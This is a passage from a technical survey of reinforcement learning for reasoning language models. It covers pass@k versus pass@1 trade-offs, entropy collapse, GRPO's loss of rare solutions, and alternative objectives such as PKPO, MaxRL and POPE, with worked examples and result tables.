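Chen Yang found that training can have very different effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model, so difficulty alone doesn't determine how much a problem's solve rate changes. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the two halves of the trained model's attempts agreed closely, with 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem.

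The two problems may need different strategies, as in Liu's model. Chen Yang also points to how the base model's errors are distributed. Suppose the base model answers each of two problems correctly 10% of the time. On the first, it gives the same wrong answer in the remaining 90% of attempts, while on the second, its errors are spread evenly over 90 different answers. If we sharpen the model by squaring every probability and rescaling, the probability of the correct answer falls to 1.2% on the first problem but rises to 53% on the second. Rewarding correct answers would help on both, but on the first it would have to overcome a much more common wrong answer.

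For each of the two 1.5B models with a confirmed crossover, Chen Yang found 33 of 1,060 problems that the base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. The trained models solved 11 or 12 problems that the base model had not. Removing the 33 problems eliminates the crossover, but at k = 128 it had to, because it removes every loss and keeps every gain. Some of the losses are probably due to chance, since a model with a 1 in 128 success rate on a problem has a 37% chance of failing all of the next 128 attempts even if it hasn't changed.

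Further sampling showed that many such losses are real. In an earlier test with a lower token limit, ProRL lost 22 problems and still hadn't solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts each. Nearly all the responses were complete, so the token limit wasn't the reason. On the 33 problems, 51% to 58% of the responses gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the trained models could still solve. In about half the cases, that wrong answer was already the base model's most common error.

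ProRL often gave the wrong answer even after a good start. Chen Yang took the base model's correct solutions to nine of the lost problems and had ProRL continue them. ProRL reached the right answer in none of 288 attempts when given the first 128 tokens, and in 17% of attempts when given the first 4,096. In another case, a trained model found the overlap between regions that the correct answer, 179/250, depends on. It then abandoned that step and returned to a simpler answer, 89/125, which it gave in 125 of 128 attempts.

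### Rare successes that training never samples

GRPO samples a group of responses to each training problem, often eight. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong response's is about −0.4, so a single success has a strong effect. But if all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

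If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses (0.99⁸) contain no correct response. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 98% contain none. Zhou argues that this is how models lose rare solutions. Training doesn't reward the wrong answers in these groups, but updates from easier problems keep changing the shared parameters, and the rare solution may disappear before training samples and rewards it.

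Liu's model produces a crossover even with unlimited samples, whereas Zhou attributes the crossover to drawing too few samples in training. If Zhou is right, larger groups should help. In Chen Yang's GRPO runs, models trained with groups of 4, 8 and 16 fell behind the base model at k = 214, 178 and 234, which shows no clear trend. Yue and colleagues still found a crossover with groups of 32. However, these tests can't rule out Zhou's explanation, because for a problem with a success rate of 0.1%, raising the group size from 4 to 16 only reduces the share of groups with no correct answer from 99.6% to 98.4%.

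Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), first samples eight responses to each training problem from the base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, PBA replaces the problem's GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty protects about 70% of the problems, including many that the base model can't solve anyway. The eight-sample test is crude, since it leaves a problem with a 5% success rate unprotected about a third of the time.

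Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times each with GRPO and PBA. On the Omni-MATH test problems, GRPO raised average pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% but lowered average pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. PBA raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou looked at those the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. The GRPO models lost an average of 654 of these, and the PBA models lost an average of 91.

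Zhou also tried some alternatives, with one run of each:

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, stopped after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| Penalty for leaving the base model on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Reward for randomness on every problem | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| Skipping the problems that PBA would protect | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| PBA | 28.8% | 73.2% |

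Zhou's explanation does not easily account for the improvement from skipping problems. Empty groups already contribute nothing to GRPO, so skipping them should change nothing, and skipping the few groups with a rare success should lower pass@256. Skipping may have helped only because it reduced the amount of training, since stopping early had a similar effect on pass@256.

Zhou's figures also need an independent check. The paper reports an average of 201 lost problems across all levels of difficulty, but 654 for one level alone. One of its three GRPO runs had 1,000 steps, yet it matches Yue and colleagues' 150-step run to a tenth of a point on all four scores they reported (pass@1 and pass@256 on two benchmarks).

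PBA scores above the base model on Omni-MATH at every k tested, which seems to show a gain with no trade-off. Liu replies that ordinary GRPO made a poor trade-off, that PBA improved it, and that the base model may still overtake PBA at some k above 256. Zhou's data can't show whether it does.

### Falling entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible choices. For one token, it is

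H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99/1 split gives 0.06. The quantity exp(H) can be read as the effective number of equally likely options, which is 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and tracked their average entropy per token. It fell almost to zero, a pattern they call entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The two were closely related by

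R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on test problems and a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy can rise no further than b − a. Using only the first 36 steps for the Qwen2.5 models, the team predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

Reinforcing an answer that is already likely concentrates the distribution and lowers its entropy, while reinforcing a rare one spreads the distribution out. Entropy usually falls because, early in training, the answers a model prefers tend to be better than its others, so most updates reinforce likely answers. In the G and H example, a model that starts with only 10% of its weight on G would become more random until the weights were equal, then less random.

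The formula doesn't show that lower entropy causes the crossover. R measures accuracy, not coverage, and both accuracy and entropy change steadily during training. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship isn't universal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that training with random rewards can raise entropy and accuracy together, and warns against attributing better performance to a fall in entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) changed the limits on how far each update can move a token's probability. Accuracy suffered when entropy collapsed. It also suffered when entropy grew too much, because very random responses rarely earned any reward.

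Entropy per token may also fail to measure the variety that matters, which is variety in strategy. A model that settles on one strategy can still express it in many ways. In one of Liu's simulations, the entropy over strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while the entropy over tokens rose from 6.85 to 7.27.

One way to limit the fall is to penalise the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The usual penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the base model's, averaged over the trained model's responses. Cui and colleagues set this penalty to zero by default, so nothing in those runs kept the models close to their base models.

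The usual KL penalty does little to protect rare answers. If the base model gives an answer 1% of the time and the trained model drops it, scaling up the other answers in proportion, the KL divergence is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Shifting two answers from 50/50 to 99/1 gives a divergence of 0.64. This may be why Chen Yang found little difference between two small penalties, one ten times weaker than the other. Zhou's larger penalty on every problem raised pass@256 by 1.9 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.2.

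Cui and colleagues instead apply the penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy, a method called KL-Cov. According to *Recipe* (2025), the team's guide to using KL-Cov in the verl training library, entropy was more than ten times higher than under GRPO when GRPO's levelled off. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32B model. These figures suggest that keeping some randomness helps training, but they don't include pass@k at large k.

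### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can also lower coverage at large k, so the loss is not unique to reinforcement learning. This can happen even though supervised fine-tuning trains a model on reference answers and doesn't depend on the model finding a correct answer by sampling. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found such a loss when they trained Llama-3-8B to answer mathematics problems without any working, and they confirmed the pattern with the 70B version.

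One explanation for the loss in coverage is overconfidence. Suppose a test has two problems. A model that always solves the first and never the second scores 50% at every k. A model that solves each problem 10% of the time scores 10% at k = 1 and 52% at k = 7. Training that turns the second model into the first raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k from k = 7 onward, so the two pass@k curves cross.

The same overconfidence appears in reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed further were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Entropy also fell on kinds of problems the models hadn't trained on, though more slowly.

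Fine-tuning does not always produce a crossover. Chen Yang's fine-tuned model, which learned from written solutions to 1,405 problems, stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested, unlike the four GRPO models. In 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers, the fine-tuned model gave 8.6, and the GRPO models gave between 4.0 and 4.4. Fine-tuning therefore also concentrated the answers, but without reducing coverage.

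The written solutions may explain the difference, since a model can learn methods from them that it would rarely or never find by sampling. But the pass@1 of Chen Yang's fine-tuned model also rose less, by about 12 points compared with 23 for the GRPO model with groups of eight. A fairer comparison would stop GRPO when its pass@1 had risen by the same 12 points and then measure both models at large k.

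## Training a model on pass@k itself

Ordinary RLVR rewards each sample separately, so it trains a model to raise pass@1. Since 2025, several teams have rewarded groups of samples instead, so that training raises pass@k directly.

Researchers have given two reasons for training on pass@k. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model may do better if it is trained for the way it will be used. A system with a verifier can try a problem k times, but ordinary training does not account for this. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, add a reason that concerns training itself. In formal mathematics, a model can train on problems whose solutions nobody knows, as long as a checker can recognise a proof. Each batch of samples is then also a search for a solution, and the search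 is less likely to succeed if the samples are nearly identical. Rewarding the batch for its best member should keep the samples varied.

### The gradient and its weights

Training moves a model's parameters along the gradient, written ∇, which gives the direction in which a score rises fastest. For a single problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chain rule gives

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

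Here ∇p is the gradient of pass@1. The factor in front of it is never negative, so the two objectives never conflict on any single problem. The factor only changes how much weight the problem gets. For k = 8, the weight is 5.6 at p = 0.05, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and less than a millionth at p = 0.9. It equals 1 at a success rate of about 26%, so compared with ordinary training, pass@8 training strengthens the updates from problems below that rate and weakens those from problems above it.

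The update can be small even when the weight is large, because ∇p is tiny when the model almost never succeeds. Suppose p depends on one parameter through an S-shaped logistic curve, so that ∇p = p(1 − p). The pass@k gradient is then kp(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). For k = 8 this is a success rate of 11%, compared with 50% for pass@1. At p = 0.001 the pass@8 gradient is about a fortieth of its maximum.

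### Rewarding a group of samples

Tang and colleagues estimate this gradient by drawing k samples and giving each one an advantage equal to the group's score minus the score the group would have had without it. If exactly one sample is correct, only that sample has a positive advantage. If two or more are correct, removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so the group adds nothing to the gradient. With k = 8, a group contains exactly one correct sample 28% of the time at p = 0.05 and 3% of the time at p = 0.5.

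They also tried subtracting the group's average advantage from every sample, which discourages the wrong ones. They call this biased because it no longer follows the pass@k gradient exactly. They prove that it optimises the expected score of a group with one sample removed, which is pass@(k − 1). With k = 8, the model is training on pass@7, which makes little practical difference.

Walder and Karkhanis's method, PKPO, draws more than k samples and averages the same kind of advantage over every possible group of k. With 16 samples and k = 8, if only one sample is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.5. If four are correct, each of those four gets 0.06, and if eight are correct, each of those eight gets less than 0.001. Averaging makes the estimate less noisy and lets k change during training.

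PKPO's advantages are never negative, so their average is above zero whenever any sample earns credit. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) show in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this adds avoidable noise, and they subtract a baseline to make the average zero. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the baseline reduced gradient variance by an average of 77.4%. Compared with PKPO, pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher on that model and 5.2% higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

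### What happened to the first answer

In Tang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the effect depended on how hard the problems were for the model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model already had a pass@4 of about 90% on the MATH training problems, so few groups contained a lone success and the choice of objective made no clear difference. On HARP, which has harder problems, training the same model on pass@4 gave a significantly higher pass@4 than ordinary training and a similar pass@1. The team measured this only on the problems used for training.

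The result was clearer for programming. They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on CodeContests, a set of about 13,000 contest problems, and tested it on new problems from CodeContests and another collection, TACO.

| Test problems | Trained on | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | pass@1 | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% |
| CodeContests | pass@8 | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| TACO, easy | pass@1 | 29.9% | 34.5% | 38.2% |
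| TACO, easy | pass@8 | 29.6% | 43.2% | 48.9% |
| TACO, hard | pass@1 | 8.1% | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| TACO, hard | pass@8 | 7.8% | 14.4% | 18.0% |

Training on pass@8 raised pass@100 by 12 points on CodeContests and lowered pass@1 by 5.6. On the two parts of TACO, pass@100 rose by 10.7 and 6.2 points, while pass@1 fell by only 0.3 on each. Pass@8 also rose above its starting value during this training, whereas ordinary training lowered it, so the new objective did more than preserve the model's initial variety.

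Walder and Karkhanis compared ordinary training (k = 1) with pass@8 training and found losses on two kinds of task and large gains on a third. They tested models on MATH, programming, and the easier puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test in which a model must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model and test | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
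|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

The smaller differences call for some caution. The Llama model with ordinary training gains 0.07 points on HumanEval from pass@1 to pass@2, then 1.77 from pass@2 to pass@4. On a fixed set of samples, an extra attempt can never add more than the one before it, so these figures must come from different samples or different stages of training.

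The ARC-AGI-1 result is far too large for that to matter. Ordinary training stalled, and the Gemma model found a correct answer to only 12% of its training puzzles over the whole run. With pass@8 training, it found one for 84%. Ordinary training with a bonus for randomness, tuned separately for each model and test, reached only 25%.

Walder and Karkhanis also trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. It finished with the same pass@1 as a model trained on pass@1 throughout, and a higher pass@k at every larger k they tested. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Chen, Qin and colleagues similarly found that a pass@k reward made a model explore more varied outputs, which then improved its ability to exploit what it had learned. They also derived a formula for the advantages, which made training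 more efficient.

### Interference between problems

If the two gradients agree on every problem, pass@1 can fall only because training averages over many problems. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that all problems share the model's parameters, so an update that helps with one can harm another. Two problems interfere negatively if the dot product of their pass@1 gradients is negative, which means that a small step along one problem's gradient raises the success rate on that problem but lowers it on the other.

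Each problem x also has an agreement score a(x), which is the dot product of its own gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. A negative score means that improving on this problem makes the model worse on average. If w(x) is the problem's pass@k weight, then

∇pass@k · ∇pass@1 = average of w(x)a(x) = (average of w) × |∇pass@1|² + cov(w, a)

where both gradients are now averages over all problems. The first term on the right can't be negative. The objectives conflict exactly when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it, which requires the problems with large weights to be the ones with negative agreement.

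Suppose 90% of problems have a success rate of 0.9 and an agreement of +1, and the other 10% have a success rate of 0.05 and an agreement of −1. The plain average agreement is 0.8, so ordinary training improves pass@1. With pass@8 weights, the easy problems count for almost nothing and the weighted average is about −0.56. A small step that raises pass@8 therefore lowers pass@1.

Barakat and colleagues give a smaller example with two problems that look almost identical to the model but have opposite answers. The model solves the first 86% of the time and the second 10% of the time. A single pass@10 update raises average pass@10 from 83% to 95% but lowers average pass@1 from 48% to 46%. As in the 60/40 example, the model is hedging. It can't tell the problems apart, so it moves probability to the answer it rarely gave.

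They looked for the same conflict in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 2,000 MATH problems and 32 samples of each. For the 8B Llama model, they kept 464 easy problems, with success rates above 85%, and 86 hard ones, with success rates below 10%. The average agreement was 0.0028 without weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. For a 7B Qwen model, with 627 easy problems and only 29 hard ones, the weights lowered the average from 0.030 to −0.274. The weighted agreement stayed negative for all the cut-offs they tried on the Llama model. But all these cut-offs exclude problems of medium difficulty, and the team measured gradients only in the model's last hidden layer, so the test shows that conflict can occur but not how common it is.

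A full training run avoids both restrictions. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five runs and tested it on 500 other MATH problems. After 500 steps, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, started at 0.03 and ended at −0.25. The experiment covers one small model and one value of k. The theory describes only a single small step, so the conflict could ease later in training.

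On programming problems, 5.6% of HumanEval pairs interfered negatively for a 1.5B Qwen model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 23.3% of pairs among 60 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. These counts alone are little evidence about pass@k, because the five strongest conflicts on HumanEval were between problems the model already solved in 69% to 100% of attempts, which get almost no weight at large k. The team also found that the HumanEval problems with large weights tended to have negative agreement, which is more relevant to pass@k.

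### The case for keeping pass@k as a diagnostic

In November 2025, Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argued that pass@k is useful for examining a model but unsuitable as a training objective. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@k evidently reaches correct answers without favouring them, and this is worth knowing. The objection to training on the metric has several parts:

- On each problem, the pass@k gradient points the same way as the pass@1 gradient, so it offers no new direction in which to search.
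- When p is close to zero, the weight is close to k, but a model that samples no correct answer gets no gradient to multiply.
- When p is close to 1, the weight vanishes and the model has no reason to become more reliable.
- As a model settles on one kind of solution, pass@k approaches pass@1, and drawing k samples is wasted effort.

Yu concludes that a high pass@k results from good exploration and that training should encourage exploration directly.

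The argument about direction is correct for a single problem, but Barakat and colleagues showed that it fails for an average over many, because the new weights can change the direction of the overall update, for better or worse. Pass@k training gets no signal at p = 0, but ordinary RLVR has the same limit. This is a reason to doubt that pass@k training can solve problems the model never gets right, but not a reason to prefer pass@1.

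Yu's account of how a model loses variety also covers the case where a problem has two kinds of correct solution. If training almost never samples the second kind, it reinforces only the first. This does no harm on that problem, because a model that always gives the first kind is always right. The loss matters only if the second kind is needed for another problem.

The vanishing weight near p = 1 is Yu's strongest point for anyone who needs single answers. Raising a success rate from 50% to 90% adds less than half a percentage point to pass@8, but someone who reads only one answer would see errors fall from one in two to one in ten.

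### Training on the logarithm of p

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective that keeps the emphasis on hard problems without ignoring the easy ones. Instead of p, its method, MaxRL, aims to maximise log p, the quantity that supervised learning maximises when it trains a model on correct answers. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, and 1/p is the sum of a geometric series:

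1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …

Multiplying both sides by ∇p turns the kth term on the right into (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p, which is 1/k times the pass@k gradient. Therefore

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary RLVR uses only the first term of the sum, pass@k training uses one later term, and maximum likelihood uses all of them. If the sum stops after T terms, the weight on a problem is (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p. The table compares this weight with the others, including GRPO's, which is 1/√(p(1 − p)) because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

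| Objective | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | under 0.000001 |
| MaxRL, 8 terms | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

MaxRL's weight never falls below 1, so training always pushes the model to become more reliable. GRPO's weight rises again as p approaches 1. The paper suggests that this extra weight on nearly solved problems may contribute to the loss of pass@k under ordinary RLVR, but does not test the idea in detail.

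The method needs only a small change to ordinary training. It averages the update over the successful samples instead of over all N samples. The paper proves that this is an unbiased estimate of the sum of the first N terms. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in ordinary RLVR it only reduces noise. If all N samples fail, MaxRL makes no update, just like ordinary RLVR.

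In one experiment, small transformers learned to solve computer-generated mazes. A model trained with MaxRL on 4 samples per maze had higher pass@k at every k tested than one trained on 128 samples per maze with RLOO, which optimises pass@1. In another experiment, a model with 360 million parameters trained on the GSM8K training problems for up to 50 passes. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, while their pass@k fell sharply. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them at around 30 passes, and its pass@k stayed above the original model's for much of the run.

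The team also trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight cases, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and the GRPO model. Its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. With a perfect verifier, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

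These comparisons with GRPO and RLOO are good evidence that MaxRL beats the usual objectives, but they don't show that it beats pass@k training. The weights suggest MaxRL should give better single answers and pass@k training should do better at its chosen k. MaxRL can still train a model to hedge, because its objective is the logarithmic score. In the 60/40 example, that objective favours a model that gives the first answer only 60% of the time.

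### Problems with no successes to reward

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested pass@k training on problems well beyond the model's ability. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed each one in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Raising k in training consistently reduced both the number of these problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts and its average reward.

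Qu and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that pass@k training needs occasional successes to reinforce, and the model almost never succeeded on these problems. The second is that it gives wrong samples credit. In the simplest form, every member of a successful group gets the group's reward. With 16 samples, one of them correct, and k = 8, a wrong sample shares a group with the correct one in 7 of 15 cases, so it gets 47% of the correct sample's reward. This narrows the difference in reward between correct and wrong samples, which the model learns from. The second reason depends on the estimator, however, because the baseline in PKPO removes the credit for wrong samples.

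Their own method, POPE, gives the model the opening of a human-written solution as a hint and lets it continue. It trains on each problem both with and without the hint. After training, the model solved 42.5% of the hard problems within 16 attempts without hints, compared with 32.9% after ordinary training on the same problems and 7.4% for the original model. Adding an equal number of easy problems to the training set lowered the score to 38.9% with POPE and 23.8% with ordinary training. When the training set included a thousand easy problems, pass@1 on HMMT 2025, a school mathematics contest, was 40.5% with POPE and 37.0% with ordinary training.

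POPE's results seem to contradict the success of pass@8 training on ARC-AGI-1, but the starting points may explain the difference. The ARC-AGI-1 models found some answers even under ordinary training, while POPE deliberately excluded every problem its model had solved. Giving rare successes more weight can help a model learn from them, but only if some occur during training. The two studies also used different models, tasks and training set-ups, and nobody has yet tested this explanation separately from those differences.

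### Repeated programs

Pass@k training is supposed to produce varied samples, and Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether it does. Their paper, the third in this literature called *Beyond Pass@k*, measures variety with JPlag, a code plagiarism detector that compares the structure of two programs and ignores changes such as new variable names. The team trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three programming benchmarks and compared each with its starting model on every test problem. The table shows the average change in percentage points over 2,745 such comparisons, and how often the programs became more varied.

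| Training reward | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | More varied programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct program | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 | 36.1% |
| Pass@k, Tang and colleagues' method | +4.5 | +11.3 | +12.4 | 66.9% |
| Pass@k, PKPO | +7.2 | +14.9 | +15.5 | 60.0% |
| Each correct program, plus a reward for variety | +16.4 | +19.7 | +17.3 | 77.4% |

Ordinary training usually made the programs more alike, while both pass@k methods usually made them less alike, even though neither explicitly rewards variety. The largest gains came from the team's own method in the last row, which rewards correct programs in the ordinary way and adds a bonus for each program that makes the group less repetitive.

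That method also had the best average pass@1, so increasing variety need not lower the accuracy of the first answer. The varied samples probably helped the model find better programs during training, which is real exploration of the kind Yu recommended. However, pass@1 fell on 28.7% of the problems, compared with 13.5% under ordinary training. JPlag also can't detect whether two programs with different structures use different algorithms, so some of the measured variety may be of little use.

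### Hedging or harder problems

Pass@k can rise because a model hedges or because it learns to solve harder problems. Pass@1 helps to distinguish the two, because hedging lowers it. On MATH, HumanEval and CodeContests, training on pass@8 raised pass@k and lowered pass@1. On ARC-AGI-1, both scores rose severalfold, which hedging alone could not have achieved.

These results suggest that pass@k training helps a model learn harder problems when it solves many of its training problems rarely, but often enough for a batch to include a success. For k = 8, success rates around 10% are the most useful. If the model already solves most of the problems and is unsure about the rest, pass@k training mainly teaches it to spread its answers. If it never solves the problems, there are no successes to reinforce, and hints or easier versions are more promising.

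A model may also learn new solutions to some problems and hedge on others, and a level average pass@1 can hide both effects. One way to separate them is to finish with a phase of pass@1 training, which removes the reward for hedging. The run that switched from k = 8 to k = 1 kept its advantage at larger k, so hedging probably doesn't explain all of its gain. But pass@1 training reduces variety gradually, so a longer final phase might have removed some of the remaining advantage.

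Hedging may be what users need from a system that can check eight attempts. On CodeContests, Tang and colleagues' pass@8 model solved 41.7% of the problems within ten attempts, against 35.1% for the model trained on pass@1. But a user who has no tests to pick out the correct program and takes the first answer would be right 20.6% of the time with the pass@8 model, against 26.2% with the pass@1 model. Tests that accept wrong programs also reduce the benefit, because the pass@8 model relies more on testing.
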